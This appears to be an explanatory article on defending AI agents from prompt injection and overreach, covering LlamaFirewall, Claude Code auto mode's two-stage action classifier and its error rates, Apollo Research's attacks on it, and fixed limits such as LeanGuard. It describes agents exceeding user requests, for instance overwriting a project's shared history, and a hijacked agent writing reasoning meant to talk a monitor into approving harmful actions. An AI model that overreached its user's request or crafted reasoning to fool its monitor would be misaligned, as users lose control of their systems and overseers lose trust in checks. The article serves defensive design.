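According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. On Meta's own data, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate, while AlignmentCheck caught 83% with a 2.5% false positive rate. AlignmentCheck also needs a large LLM, whereas PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, so the value of AlignmentCheck depends on catching attacks that PromptGuard 2 misses. Meta's researchers called AlignmentCheck "still experimental" at release.

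The protection also made the agents less useful. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

AlignmentCheck is vulnerable because it reads the agent's reasoning. If an injection has already taken over the agent, the agent may write reasoning that makes a harmful action sound sensible, and AlignmentCheck's LLM could accept it.

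### How Claude Code approves actions

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, software handles the approvals in three tiers:

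1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier has two stages. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no with one token. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. The two prompts differ only in the last instruction, so the server can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first stage.

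The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving an action, and leaving out the results keeps the classifier from reading instructions hidden in files and web pages. But without the results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, including everything made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

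A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds a likely prompt injection. Another check runs when an agent gives part of its task to a second agent. The first agent's instruction looks to the second agent like a user request, so the classifier has to judge the instruction while it still has access to the user's original request.

The next table gives the error rates that Anthropic published with the original design.

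| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

This is a cascade in which a slow second stage has to confirm any flag from the fast first stage. As expected, the second stage removes false alarms (95% of them) but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

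In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. Changes to the classifier's instructions haven't fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

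With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, the classifier would wrongly block at least one action in 18% of tasks with 50 checked actions, assuming independent errors. The fast stage alone would do so in 99% of them. When an action is blocked, the agent continues the task with the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user.

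Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

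In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

An outside test of prompt injection gives little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models without it. Nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, so the classifier had few attacks left to stop.

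### What a fixed limit can guarantee

All these classifiers make mistakes, so an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through. Suppose the shop's classifier catches 95% of fraudulent refund calls, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the software shuts the agent down after three blocked calls, as Claude Code does in sessions with no user present, the chance falls to about 14%.

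Unlike a classifier, a fixed limit doesn't estimate anything. If the refund tool rejects any amount above $50, an attacker can't get a $51 refund, no matter how many times they try. The limit holds even if the attacker has fooled both the agent and the classifier, as long as the tool's own software enforces it.

A limit on what the agent may do also makes the classifier's misses cheaper. If attackers make *n* attempts, the classifier has recall *r* and each successful attempt costs *L*, the expected loss is

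*n*(1 − *r*)*L*.

The classifier reduces the share of attempts that succeed, and the limit reduces how much the shop loses each time one does. The next table shows what 100 fraudulent requests for $2,000 refunds could cost the shop, assuming that attackers settle for $50 if they can't get more.

| Protection | Refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $200,000 |
| Classifier with 95% recall | 5 | $10,000 |
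| Limit of $50 per refund | 100 | $5,000 |
| Both | 5 | $250 |

The limit alone saves more than the classifier alone in this example, but someone at the shop now has to approve every legitimate refund above $50. The limit also can't distinguish an honest $40 claim from a dishonest one, which a classifier might be able to do from the conversation.

A guard can enforce limits more detailed than a maximum amount. *LEANGUARD* (2026) enforces a formal policy written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect. With the guard, no call that the policy forbids went through. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The 70.9% figure comes from runs in which agents were told why a call had failed.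 When the guard refused calls without giving a reason, completion fell to 68.9%.

This guarantee covers only what the policy describes. If the shop's policy allows a refund whenever the courier's record is marked "lost", and a stranger can edit that record, the guard will allow the stranger's refund. The method also works only when each tool's effect is known, and LeanGuard can't determine the effect of tools such as shell commands. A single shell command can do almost anything, which is why Claude Code sends such commands to a classifier.

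Fixed limits also take work to maintain, and people loosen them when they get in the way. Anthropic describes running an agent in an isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs its own setup. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broad rules while it is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

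Some rules that look fixed still depend on a classifier. Anthropic now has "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user's permission can't override them, but the classifier still has to recognize that a command sends secrets out. A network rule that allows connections only to listed addresses would block a transfer to any other address, whatever it contained.

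Companies can combine auto mode with separate restrictions on their agents. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto routes its agents' tool traffic through a proxy with its own restrictions, so the agents already have narrow permissions before auto mode judges anything.

Permissions can also reduce the number of calls that need a classifier. If 40 of the shop agent's 50 calls only read the public product catalog, the software can let them through by rule. With ten calls left to check, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would interrupt 9.6% of harmless tasks instead of 39%, and add 1.5 seconds instead of 7.5.
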